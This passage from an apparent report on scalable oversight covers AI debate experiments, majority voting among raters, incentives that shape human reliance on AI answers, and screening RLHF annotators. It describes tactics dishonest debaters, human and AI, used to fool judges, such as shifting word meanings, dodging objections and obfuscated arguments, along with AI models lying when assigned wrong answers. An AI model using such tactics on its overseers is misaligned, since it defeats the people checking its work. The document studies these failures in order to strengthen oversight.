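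### OpenAI's physics debates

Barnes and colleagues ran their debates in 2019, using short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a large, systematic advantage, one they could recognise without collecting hundreds of judgements.

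Contractors and researchers took part, but the writeup doesn't include pay rates, accuracy figures, or the number of debates. The team planned to offer a bounty for breaking the debate rules once the rules seemed to work, but at the time of writing they were still finding failures themselves. The work is useful mainly as a record of how dishonest debaters won.

At first, the debaters exchanged free-form statements, and the dishonest one could avoid difficult questions. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent asked what that meant and then posed a different question. Judges found it hard to remember which objections each side had answered. Dishonest debaters could also break a problem into claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed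 to do worse when they used their words to attack such a case instead of making their own.

The team responded with a stricter format. Each debater made a short argument of two to four claims and then objected to the other's. Each later round was about one disputed objection from the round before, until the disagreement was narrow enough for the judge to settle. Whoever won that last point won the debate.

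This made exact wording matter a lot, and debaters had only 250 characters for each argument. One dishonest debater claimed that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air inside it, the total displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

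The proposed remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't choose the meaning that best suits the opponent's later argument. If it says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from there to the spilling water. If it says the air counts too, she attacks the claim about displacement. If copies give different answers, she shows the judge the contradiction. In the theoretical version of debate, where a simple algorithm replaces the judge, cross-examination greatly widens the range of problems debate can solve.

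Because developers can't copy a person the way they can copy an AI model, Barnes and colleagues suggested that human debaters work in pairs, with one partner outside the room. If a debater suspects her opponent of changing his meaning, his partner comes in, reads only the earlier part of the debate, and answers the same question. Her own partner then tries to guess which answer came from the person who hadn't seen the rest, and a correct guess wins the debate.

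A commenter on the writeup pointed out a problem with this rule: a blind guess is right half the time. Suppose the prize is $1,000 and a debater thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. She expects $200 if she carries on and $500 if she makes a groundless challenge, even if a wrong guess loses her the debate. Any debater who expected to lose would therefore challenge at once. The team hadn't tested the rule. They also suggested replaying the debate from the disputed point, but a losing debater could keep doing this forever. Replaying therefore requires good faith, which would be harder to rely on with a cash prize.

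### Arguments too long to check

The team had no remedy for arguments so long or confusing that neither debater could find the flaw. Elizabeth Barnes ran into one while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster, to argue for one of the pipes. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but as the honest debater she couldn't identify the mistaken step. She later named this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

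In the example of adding up 1,024 numbers, a debater can find the error in about ten steps if she can always tell which half has the wrong total. If she knows only that the grand total is wrong, she has to guess which half to challenge each time, and her chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so the dishonest debater would nearly always win, even if he didn't know where the flaw was. A prize for winning would give debaters a reason to write such arguments. A buyer who withheld the prize whenever the judge was confused would also deny it to honest debaters who had done nothing wrong.

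Michael and colleagues did not find that obfuscated arguments were a significant problem in their own debates. But their questions were about short stories, and debaters could settle them by quoting the text. A dispute about how distant parts of a large program interact may be more like the physics questions.

### Debates about short stories

Parrish and colleagues published two experiments in 2022 in which debates did not significantly improve people's answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. Each debater made a single argument in one experiment and could also reply once in the other. Judges could skim the passage for 90 seconds, so they may have learned as much from skimming as from the debaters. Michael and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier work, don't mention pay when they describe it.

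For their own experiment, they used science-fiction stories and didn't let judges read them. They recruited 19 people to take turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. A debater could write 750 characters in each round, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotes so the judge could trust them. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Judges saw the two debaters' speeches only once both were ready, because liars often took longer to write theirs.

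The people in this experiment competed for places on three leaderboards, one for judges, one for debaters defending right answers and one for debaters defending wrong ones. The same people judged and debated, and all of them were university employees. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, and the paper mentions no bonus for debaters who won.

A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round she asked for. This is a proper scoring rule, so she maximized her expected score by reporting the probabilities she believed. A debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability the judge assigned to the debater's answer.

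The debaters' scoring rule gives a debater with a weak case less reason to take risks than a winner-take-all prize would. A debater scores −1 if the judge ends up 50% sure of her answer, −0.15 at 90% and −3.32 at 10%. Suppose the judge is undecided, and the debater could make a bold claim that is equally likely to take the judge to 90% or 10%. She would average −1.74 by making it, so she does better to leave the judge in doubt. If a prize went to whichever answer the judge finally favoured, the bold claim wouldn't lower her average winnings. The leaderboard may therefore have encouraged debaters with wrong answers to confuse judges more than persuade them, though the researchers didn't test this.

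They collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023, including some in which GPT-4 did the arguing.

| | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds | Judges' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. Only the judges of human debates beat this on average. The penalty for extra rounds and the judges' overconfidence both help explain why the other settings did not. A judge who is right 74% of the time averages −0.83 before any penalty if she always says she is 74% sure, and −1.18 if she always says 95%.

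Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies they got wrong, judges never got the key evidence out of the consultant. GPT-4 fooled judges much less often. Judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because they could spot its clumsy lies but could never be sure it was telling the truth.

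The mistakes in human debates were different. In 46% of these mistakes, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% she stopped after a single round, before anyone could answer a lie. The penalty for extra rounds was too small to justify stopping so early. For example, suppose a judge is 90% sure, and another round has a five in six chance of making her 98% sure and a one in six chance of bringing her back to 50%. Her expected score is −0.47 if she stops and −0.33 if she continues, including the penalty. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges stopped early to avoid the effort of another round, which the scoring hadn't accounted for. If so, a place on a leaderboard wasn't enough to make up for that effort.

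At least one debater who was defending the right answer lied on purpose because it seemed the best way to win. The judges had no instruction to punish lies, but they usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious one.

### How strong is the result?

The difference between 84% and 74% has a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if debate had no real advantage over consultancy. Some readers thought this evidence was too weak for the paper's optimistic conclusion. The four settings form six pairs, and the researchers reported a significant difference in accuracy only for this one, without correcting for multiple comparisons. The researchers replied that they had expected a difference in this pair from the start, and that the sample was small because each human debate took about two hours of people's time.

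The result is fragile. The published percentages imply that judges got 24 debates and 25 consultancies wrong. With one more wrong verdict in the debates, the p-value would have been about 0.06. A rough 95% confidence interval for debate's advantage over consultancy runs from about zero to 21 percentage points.

Debates began in February, but the researchers added consultancy only in June, so participants had months of practice with debate and little with consultancy. The difference between the two remained just significant (p = 0.049) after adjusting for who was judging, but that adjustment can't remove the effect of practice, which may matter more than the p-value. The two best judges, who were right in all 36 human debates they judged, were also members of the research team. Without those 36, accuracy in human debates falls to about 80%, although a fair comparison would also leave out the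 consultancies they judged, where they did less well.

### AI debaters and human judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues soon got similar numbers in a larger experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the same kind of story questions but had AI models do all the arguing. They recruited 30 human judges through Pareto, an annotation platform, and after a trial period kept the 21 who agreed with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. They avoided selecting judges for accuracy because a buyer with a question nobody can check would have no correct answers to compare against.

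In the main test, the judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert. They were right in 88% of debates, 78% of consultancies, and 60% of cases without expert help. A debate lasted three rounds, and the consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater so that judges read about the same amount either way. Debate's advantage was clear when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048).

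The judges were also good at knowing when they might be wrong. When they read finished debates, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. A buyer could act on the confident verdicts and pay for expert audits of the rest.

Asking questions did not make judges more accurate in debates. This is surprising, because Michael and colleagues had suggested that judges' questions were one reason their debates worked when those of Parrish and colleagues hadn't. Hiding the story from judges now looks like a better explanation. Debates may not need to be long either. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker models became less accurate as debates went on. Nobody ran this test with human judges, but a buyer who pays debaters by the round could end up paying for rounds that make the verdict less accurate.

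None of the ten human experiments that Khan and colleagues list compared different ways of paying judges. The researchers did vary how hard the AI experts tried to win, which is the closest this literature comes to raising a prize. In the strongest version, the system wrote 16 drafts of each argument and submitted the one that another model thought most likely to persuade the judge. With AI judges, more of this selection made verdicts more accurate in debates, where greater persuasiveness helped debaters most when they were defending the truth. It made verdicts less accurate in consultancies, where greater persuasiveness helped consultants most when they were lying.

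If people respond in the same way, a larger prize would help the buyer in a debate and hurt the buyer in a consultancy. But choosing among drafts only roughly approximates the effect of paying people, who might read the story more closely or look for ways around the rules. Human judges were also less accurate when the AI debaters were weaker, but those debaters were different models, so effort may not explain the difference in accuracy.

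Judges' high accuracy can be misleading. AI models trained to be honest sometimes conceded when the researchers assigned them the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues point out that if the wrong side always conceded, judges would always be right, but debate would be useless on questions where neither people nor the model know the right answer. They chose questions with plausible wrong answers to make concessions less likely. A buyer who tested a payment rule on unusually honest people could be misled in a similar way.

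Verified quotes also mattered. When the researchers removed them and left only the experts' own words, an AI judge became less accurate in both protocols. It did best with quotes and no argument. In a survey during the project, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. The honest side's poor choice of quotes contributed to two-thirds of the wrong verdicts in debates. For a program, the equivalent of a quote might be a test the judge can watch run.

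### Judges who lack skill, and judges with opinions

In the story experiments, the judge knew less than the debaters only because the researchers hid the text. The laboratory, by contrast, has all the code for its file-clearing program, but nobody there can follow it. When Khan and colleagues gave a weaker AI judge the same information as stronger debaters, debate didn't improve the judge's answers. They thought the judge might not have been good enough at weighing arguments.

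In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to create a gap in skill between people and AI models. They hired five judges who couldn't program, all of whom had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Each judge saw a short piece of code and had to say which of two outputs it would produce, with help from one AI consultant or two AI debaters. The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges could search the web but seldom did. The researchers don't mention pay in their account of the pilots.

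They dropped the project because the models were poor liars. On the easier questions, the models couldn't argue well enough for wrong answers, and one judge worked through the code by hand. On the harder ones, both honest and dishonest models made too many mistakes, such as one consultant's claim that 14 is less than 5. Judges did so well with a single consultant that debate could add little. The pilots therefore don't show whether debate works for judges who lack a skill, and they are weak evidence about today's models, which may lie much better than those of 2024.

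Judges may also already hold strong opinions on a question, which is unlikely when it concerns the plot of an obscure story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges, including people from groups with different beliefs, on factual claims about COVID-19. Across 448 debate sessions, their accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. With a consultant, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultants often strengthened a judge's initial belief when they agreed with it, whether or not it was true, and often met resistance when they disagreed.

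The gain from debate was about seven points, compared with 28 points over unaided judges in the main experiment by Khan and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the questions and judges differed, but a laboratory shouldn't expect gains as large as 28 points when its judges already think they know the answer. An engineer who is proud of the file-clearing program might be such a judge.

### What a prize for winning would reward

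These experiments compared protocols, debaters or judges, but none compared payment rules. Their accuracy figures can still give a rough idea of what a prize would do.

Suppose a buyer pays an expert $1,000 if the judge accepts her answer, and lets her choose which answer to defend. If judges are right with probability a, defending the true answer instead of a false one raises her chance of winning by 2a − 1. This holds in a debate, where a liar wins whenever the judge is wrong, and in a consultancy if a is the average of the judge's accuracy with honest experts and with dishonest ones. With the accuracies that Michael and colleagues found for human experts, defending the true answer raises her expected pay by $680 in a debate and $480 in a consultancy.

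A physicist who could save $500 worth of work by giving a glib wrong explanation would profit from lying in a consultancy but not in a debate. Given the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, however, debate might add anything from nothing to about $420 to the reward for honesty. These figures are also averages over many questions. A real expert could lie only when lies are hard to expose, and she might lie more skilfully for $1,000 than for a place on a leaderboard.

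A prize also rewards skill at debating, regardless of which side is right. Michael and colleagues compare debate with court trials, which critics say depend on the advocates' abilities and budgets. A developer can avoid unequal skill by having two copies of the same AI model argue, but two human experts will seldom be equally good. The buyer could hold a second debate with the sides swapped and a new judge. If the same person wins both, she probably won at least one through skill, so the buyer shouldn't trust either verdict, even after paying for two debates.

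Another complaint about trials is that lawyers withhold evidence to surprise the other side. A debater who knows which round is the last is tempted to do the same, because her opponent won't be able to reply. In the human debates, the judge could stop or continue after any round, so a debater who saved her best evidence might never get to use it, and one who lied might be rebutted. Like the laboratory's nightly coin toss, this works because nobody knows when the deadline will come. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance, which would be riskier with human debaters competing for money.

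Even when the right side wins, the judge may hear only part of what the debaters know. In the human debates, debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story. That was usually enough to answer one question about it, but a laboratory wants to know about every serious flaw in its program. Suppose Ben has found a second bug, which corrupts backups. If he has already convinced the judge with the empty list, mentioning the second bug won't increase his prize and will give Ana something new to dispute. Ana may know about it too, but she is arguing that the program is safe. The judge correctly rules that the program is unsafe, and the laboratory fixes the empty-list bug but leaves the second one in place.

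## What have experiments with several raters shown?

A debate ends with one judge's verdict, which can easily be wrong. A buyer can instead ask several raters about the same item and combine their answers. Suppose three raters judge whether a program is safe, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time.

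Majority voting works only if raters are right more often than not. Three raters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. Their mistakes also have to be independent, which is harder to arrange. Suppose one program in five contains code that misleads nearly everyone, so that each rater judges only 10% of those programs correctly, but 85% of the others. Each rater's overall accuracy is still 70%, but majority voting helps much less.

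| Raters voting | Accuracy, independent mistakes | Accuracy, one program in five misleads nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.0% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.8% |

In the second case, the majority will get the misleading programs wrong, so accuracy stays below 80% no matter how many raters the buyer hires. A unanimous verdict from three raters is also less reliable, as it is wrong 23% of the time, compared with 7% when the raters' mistakes are independent.

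Real raters' mistakes seem to fall somewhere between independent and identical. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers compared labellers' choices between two summaries with their own. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers' mistakes had been independent, agreement would have risen to about 81%. The labellers also agreed with one another 72% of the time. Two people who each match the researchers 73% of the time would agree on only 61% of comparisons if they disagreed with the researchers independently of each other. Shared mistakes could explain both gaps, but so could a mixture of easy comparisons and very hard ones. The researchers' own choices are also fallible, since they thought much of the noise came from the comparisons being difficult and subjective.

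### Confidence and discussion

A majority vote gives the same weight to a rater who is guessing as to one who is nearly certain. If raters state their confidence accurately, make independent mistakes and start from even odds, the buyer does best to multiply their odds. A rater who is 90% sure of a bug gives odds of 9 to 1. One who is 60% sure that there is no bug gives odds of 1.5 to 1 against it, and five such raters together give 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The confident rater outweighs all five. She would also outweigh them if she were overconfident, so a buyer who weights by confidence has good reason to pay by a proper scoring rule.

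In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues studied how people combine their confidence. Pairs of people watched two brief displays, and each person said which one contained a patch of higher contrast. When they disagreed, they talked and settled on a joint answer. Pairs with similar visual sensitivity did better than their more sensitive member did alone, even when nobody told them whether their answers were right. Pairs with very different sensitivities did worse than their more sensitive member did alone.

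Their explanation is that partners give equal weight to equally confident judgments, even though the less able partner's confidence is a weaker sign of being right. In their model, two people with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ have a joint sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Two people with sensitivities of 1 reach 1.41 together, but if one has 1 and the other 0.25, the pair reaches only 0.88, and the better person would do better alone. Pairing helps only if the weaker partner is at least 41% as sensitive as the stronger. A buyer who lets raters confer should therefore match them by ability or tell them how accurate each has been.

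Discussion can also help larger groups. For *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual estimates.

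People in the same group probably share some mistakes, but separate groups can still make different ones. A laboratory with 20 raters might therefore do better with four separate discussions than one large meeting. Neither study compared ways of paying people, and nobody in them had a reason to mislead the others, whereas critics competing for one prize would have one.

### When every rater reads the same AI answer

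Raters who never meet can still share mistakes if they all read the same AI model's answer first. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this problem in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a project led by Modulo Research, a UK organisation. They began by reanalysing conversations from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question an AI model answered more accurately than people or the model alone. The researchers suspected that people had often answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

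On those questions, participants who ended up right sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. This is only suggestive, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. If the explanation is right, the advantage will shrink as models come to know everything their overseers know.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which initially answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

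Every participant received £18.16. Half were also told they would earn a £6 bonus if an AI model that imitated their questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate. Nobody earned the bonus, and knowing about it had no significant effect. This is weak evidence about bonuses for accuracy, since participants could hardly tell how to earn this one.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. They got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these 72, the model switched to the right answer and supported it throughout the conversation. The overall figures imply that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Because correct answers were three times as common as wrong ones, participants lost more accuracy by rejecting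 correct answers than they gained by catching errors.

Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It seemed to help when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the second experiment had more time, more money and access to the internet. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants stated a probability before reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, again after reading them, and a third time after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

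The researchers changed the pay partway through. The first 67 participants earned $17.50 per completed question, or $840 in total, plus $100 if they explained their reasoning. The other 39 also earned $17.50 per question, plus $20 for reading the instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. They had to explain their reasoning for no extra pay.

| | Accuracy with GPT-4's answer | Accuracy with its answer and research questions |
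|---|---|---|
| First wave, no accuracy bonus | 74% | 72% |
| Second wave, $15 per correct answer | 74% | 75% |

The research questions made no significant difference overall. They seemed to do slight harm in the first wave, perhaps because people worked through them mechanically. Experts reviewed the questions for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. In both waves, participants could have matched or beaten their average accuracy by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

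The bonus may have led people to do more thorough research, as Recchia and colleagues suggest, but accuracy excluding the research questions was 74% in both waves. The waves also had different instructions and different people, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the bonus. The bonus was also a weaker incentive than it looks, because someone who accepted every answer could expect about $506 of the possible $675. Even a participant who was certain to find the truth would raise her expected bonus by only $3.75 on each question, for 20 minutes of careful thought.

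Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research, even when the answer was wrong, although it rose less in those cases. This also happened in the second wave, despite the bonus. In the 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias*, participants explain that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

A participant who finds no contradiction should become more confident in the AI's answer, but good research should still lower average confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a participant starts out 75% sure of the AI's answer, and research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Her confidence should rise to 80% if she finds no contradiction and fall to 33% if she finds one. Across all the wrong answers, her confidence would average 66%. The participants' confidence in wrong answers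 rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to evidence that supported the AI. However, GPT-4 was wrong about only 12 questions, and the easily found evidence on those questions may have been misleading.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. This group is tiny, but its results suggest a drawback of showing everyone the same answer. If three unassisted people were each right 73% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 82% of the time. Three people who rely on the same AI answer will tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote would correct fewer of them.

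Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to these simple methods and to non-expert judges. They know of no published test in which human judges using debate or any other oversight method did better than judges who only read a leading AI model's preferred answer.

### Paying people to think for themselves

The pay can make it sensible for a rater to accept an AI's verdict. Suppose she earns $10 for a correct verdict, the AI is right 60% of the time, and she would be right 85% of the time if she read the program herself. Reading raises her expected pay by $2.50. If reading takes $3 worth of effort, she does better to accept the AI's verdict, even though she knows her own would be more accurate.

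*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition under which a rater who cares only about her expected earnings accepts the AI's answer. The AI's accuracy must be at least her own minus λ/(γ + β), where γ is the reward for a correct verdict, β is the penalty for a wrong one and λ is the cost of effort. In the example, the threshold is 85% − 30%, or 55%.

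To correct this, the buyer can pay an extra bonus for correct answers that raters reach independently. If the bonus is λ divided by the rater's own accuracy, it equals the cost of her effort, λ, on average. Here the bonus is $3/0.85, or $3.53. She will then read the program whenever she expects to be more accurate than the AI.

The researchers tested such bonuses on 180 people in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw an AI model's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. The researchers picked ten images on which people usually did better than the AI, ten on which the AI usually did better, and ten on which the two did about equally well.

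Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a fixed 3p bonus if they had chosen to classify the image themselves and were right. The third earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus available only when the AI had low confidence.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
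| AI answers accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer outright. But the fixed bonus also gave them a reason to choose to classify the image themselves and then enter the AI's answer anyway. Some of the answers that matched the AI's must have been honest agreement, since a careful person will give the same answer as an AI that is right. However, participants also admitted to choosing to classify the image for the money when they already agreed with the AI, so the buyer was partly paying people to pretend to work independently.

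Holstein and colleagues report that the fixed bonus reduced accuracy and the targeted one improved it, both with high statistical significance. The evidence for these effects looks weaker than the evidence for the change in reliance. The differences in overall accuracy are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 would give a t-statistic of about 0.5, far too low to rule out chance. The reported values of 5 and 6 come from a test that gives more weight to participants whose results are more precise, and it may overstate how certain the differences are. The 7-point gain on images where people usually do better is more interesting, but it is only a quarter of a standard deviation.

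The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased the mental load they reported. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15 correct answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus, 16 with no bonus and 17 with the fixed one. The targeted bonus might still suit a buyer with a set number of items, but perhaps not one with a long queue and a deadline.

For a laboratory, a bigger drawback is that the targeted bonus gives raters no extra reason to check answers the AI is confident about. If the AI is confidently wrong about the file-clearing program, the bonus encourages raters to check other answers instead. The buyer also has to find out which answers were correct before it can pay, which might mean auditing a sample.

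### Dividing the work between people and AI

A buyer can also use an AI rater's confidence to decide whose rating to use. Suppose the AI is confident on 80% of items and correct on 95% of those, but correct on only 60% of the rest. If people are correct on 75% of the items in both groups, the AI alone scores 88%. Using the AI's ratings where it is confident and people's ratings elsewhere gives 91%.

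In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach on checking facts in AI outputs. Combining AI and human ratings according to the AI rater's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. Giving people an AI assistant helped further, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

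Pairing a person with an AI does not reliably bring such gains. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. As AI models improve, a buyer should therefore check that its human raters still improve the results.

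### Screening raters by agreement

Buyers also try to improve a pool of raters by choosing who joins it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI screened contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Candidates flagged sensitive text and compared outputs, and the researchers measured how often the candidates agreed with their own labels. The researchers made the final choice by judgement, but used 75% agreement on both tests as a rough cutoff. Candidates also wrote sample responses, which had to score about 6 out of 7 on average.

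Such a screen works if the researchers' labels are right, or if the buyer only wants raters who share the researchers' preferences. If the labels are sometimes wrong, it can reject the better rater. Suppose the researchers are right about 80% of two-choice test items. A candidate who is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will agree with them on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items, just short of the required 75%. Another candidate has no view of her own but guesses the researchers' answer correctly 90% of the time. She passes easily, although by the same calculation she is right only 74% of the time. Even a perfect rater would agree on only 80% of items on average, and would have a one in five chance of scoring below 75% on a 20-item test.

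This kind of screen also makes raters' mistakes more alike. If the researchers all overlook a kind of flaw, candidates who overlook it too are more likely to pass, and their later agreement will look like confirmation. If the buyer keeps checking agreement after hiring, raters also have a financial reason to hide dissent. If a contractor expects another $2,000 from the project, a disagreement that raises her chance of losing the work by two percentage points costs her an average of $40.

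Whether dissent is useful depends on what the buyer wants from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the designers' own judgement to more cases, supply independent evidence, or have authority over the model's behaviour because they represent the public. Agreement with the designers is a sensible test for raters in the first role, but it makes little sense for representatives of the public, because their disagreements are part of what the buyer is trying to learn.

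Coyne places InstructGPT mostly in the first category, since its researchers said they were training the model towards their own preferences. Anthropic, by contrast, did not filter workers by agreement in 2022, although it removed a few for very poor work. It hoped that a wider range of views would make up for less checking. A critic looking for unknown bugs is supplying evidence, so a buyer who screens critics by agreement may lose the evidence it is paying for. Screening may not help much even when the researchers' preferences are the target, since leaving out workers who agreed less with the researchers did not help in the summarisation project.

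### Raters who disagree with themselves

A buyer can instead check whether a rater scores similar material consistently, which requires neither a correct answer nor a second rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues did this in *Position* (2026), using two existing collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They compared pairs of ratings that one person had given to very similar material. Scores on a 100-point scale differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version at 0.

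In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, so their errors did not cancel out as random errors tend to. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found no personal characteristics that would let a buyer predict who would be inconsistent.

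The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not which verdicts were right. A rater can be consistent and still wrong, for example by calling everything harmful. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting these raters would produce better-trained models.

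Repeated items are cheap to add and can reveal confusing instructions as well as careless raters. Paying for consistency would be a mistake, though, because a rater could earn the full amount by scoring every item 50.

### Weighting raters by their record

A buyer can give more weight to the more accurate raters instead of excluding the less accurate ones. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, with independent mistakes. Their majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. The ideal weight for each rater is the natural logarithm of her odds of being right, which is about 2.2 for the best rater and 0.4 for each of the others. With these weights, the best rater outvotes the other two whenever they disagree with her, and accuracy rises to 90%.

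The buyer has to estimate these odds, and short records are unreliable. If the buyer audits 20 items from each of 100 raters whose true accuracy is 60%, about five raters will get at least 16 right and so appear to be at least 80% accurate.

Developers usually average labellers' feedback with equal weights. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes adjusting each labeller's weight during training according to how accurate her feedback has been. A simple version would halve a labeller's weight after each mistake. After ten checked items, a labeller with one mistake would have a weight of 1/2, and two colleagues with three mistakes each would have weights of 1/8 each, so she could outvote them both.

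Hao and Duan's labellers are players in a mathematical model who may misreport to steer the AI towards their own preferences. Giving their feedback less weight punishes them because they want influence, but a contractor who wants only her fee wouldn't care unless the buyer also tied her pay to that weight. The model therefore can't show how paid raters would respond.

Weighting is harder still when the buyer has never vetted the raters and can't check their answers. Chatbot companies sometimes show users two responses and ask which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, and counting how often each user prefers the stronger model's response. If attentive people prefer it 90% of the time, an attentive user should choose it in about 45 of 50 comparisons, and someone who clicks at random should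 choose it in about 25. The company can then train only on the choices of users who seem attentive.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users, who each made 50 comparisons. An AI scoring model made the attentive choices, and the careless ones were random. They trained one model on all the choices and another on only those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Depending on the test, the first model gave a better response than the original model in 58% to 67% of comparisons, and the second did so in 64% to 73%. This shows that the method can detect the kind of carelessness they simulated.

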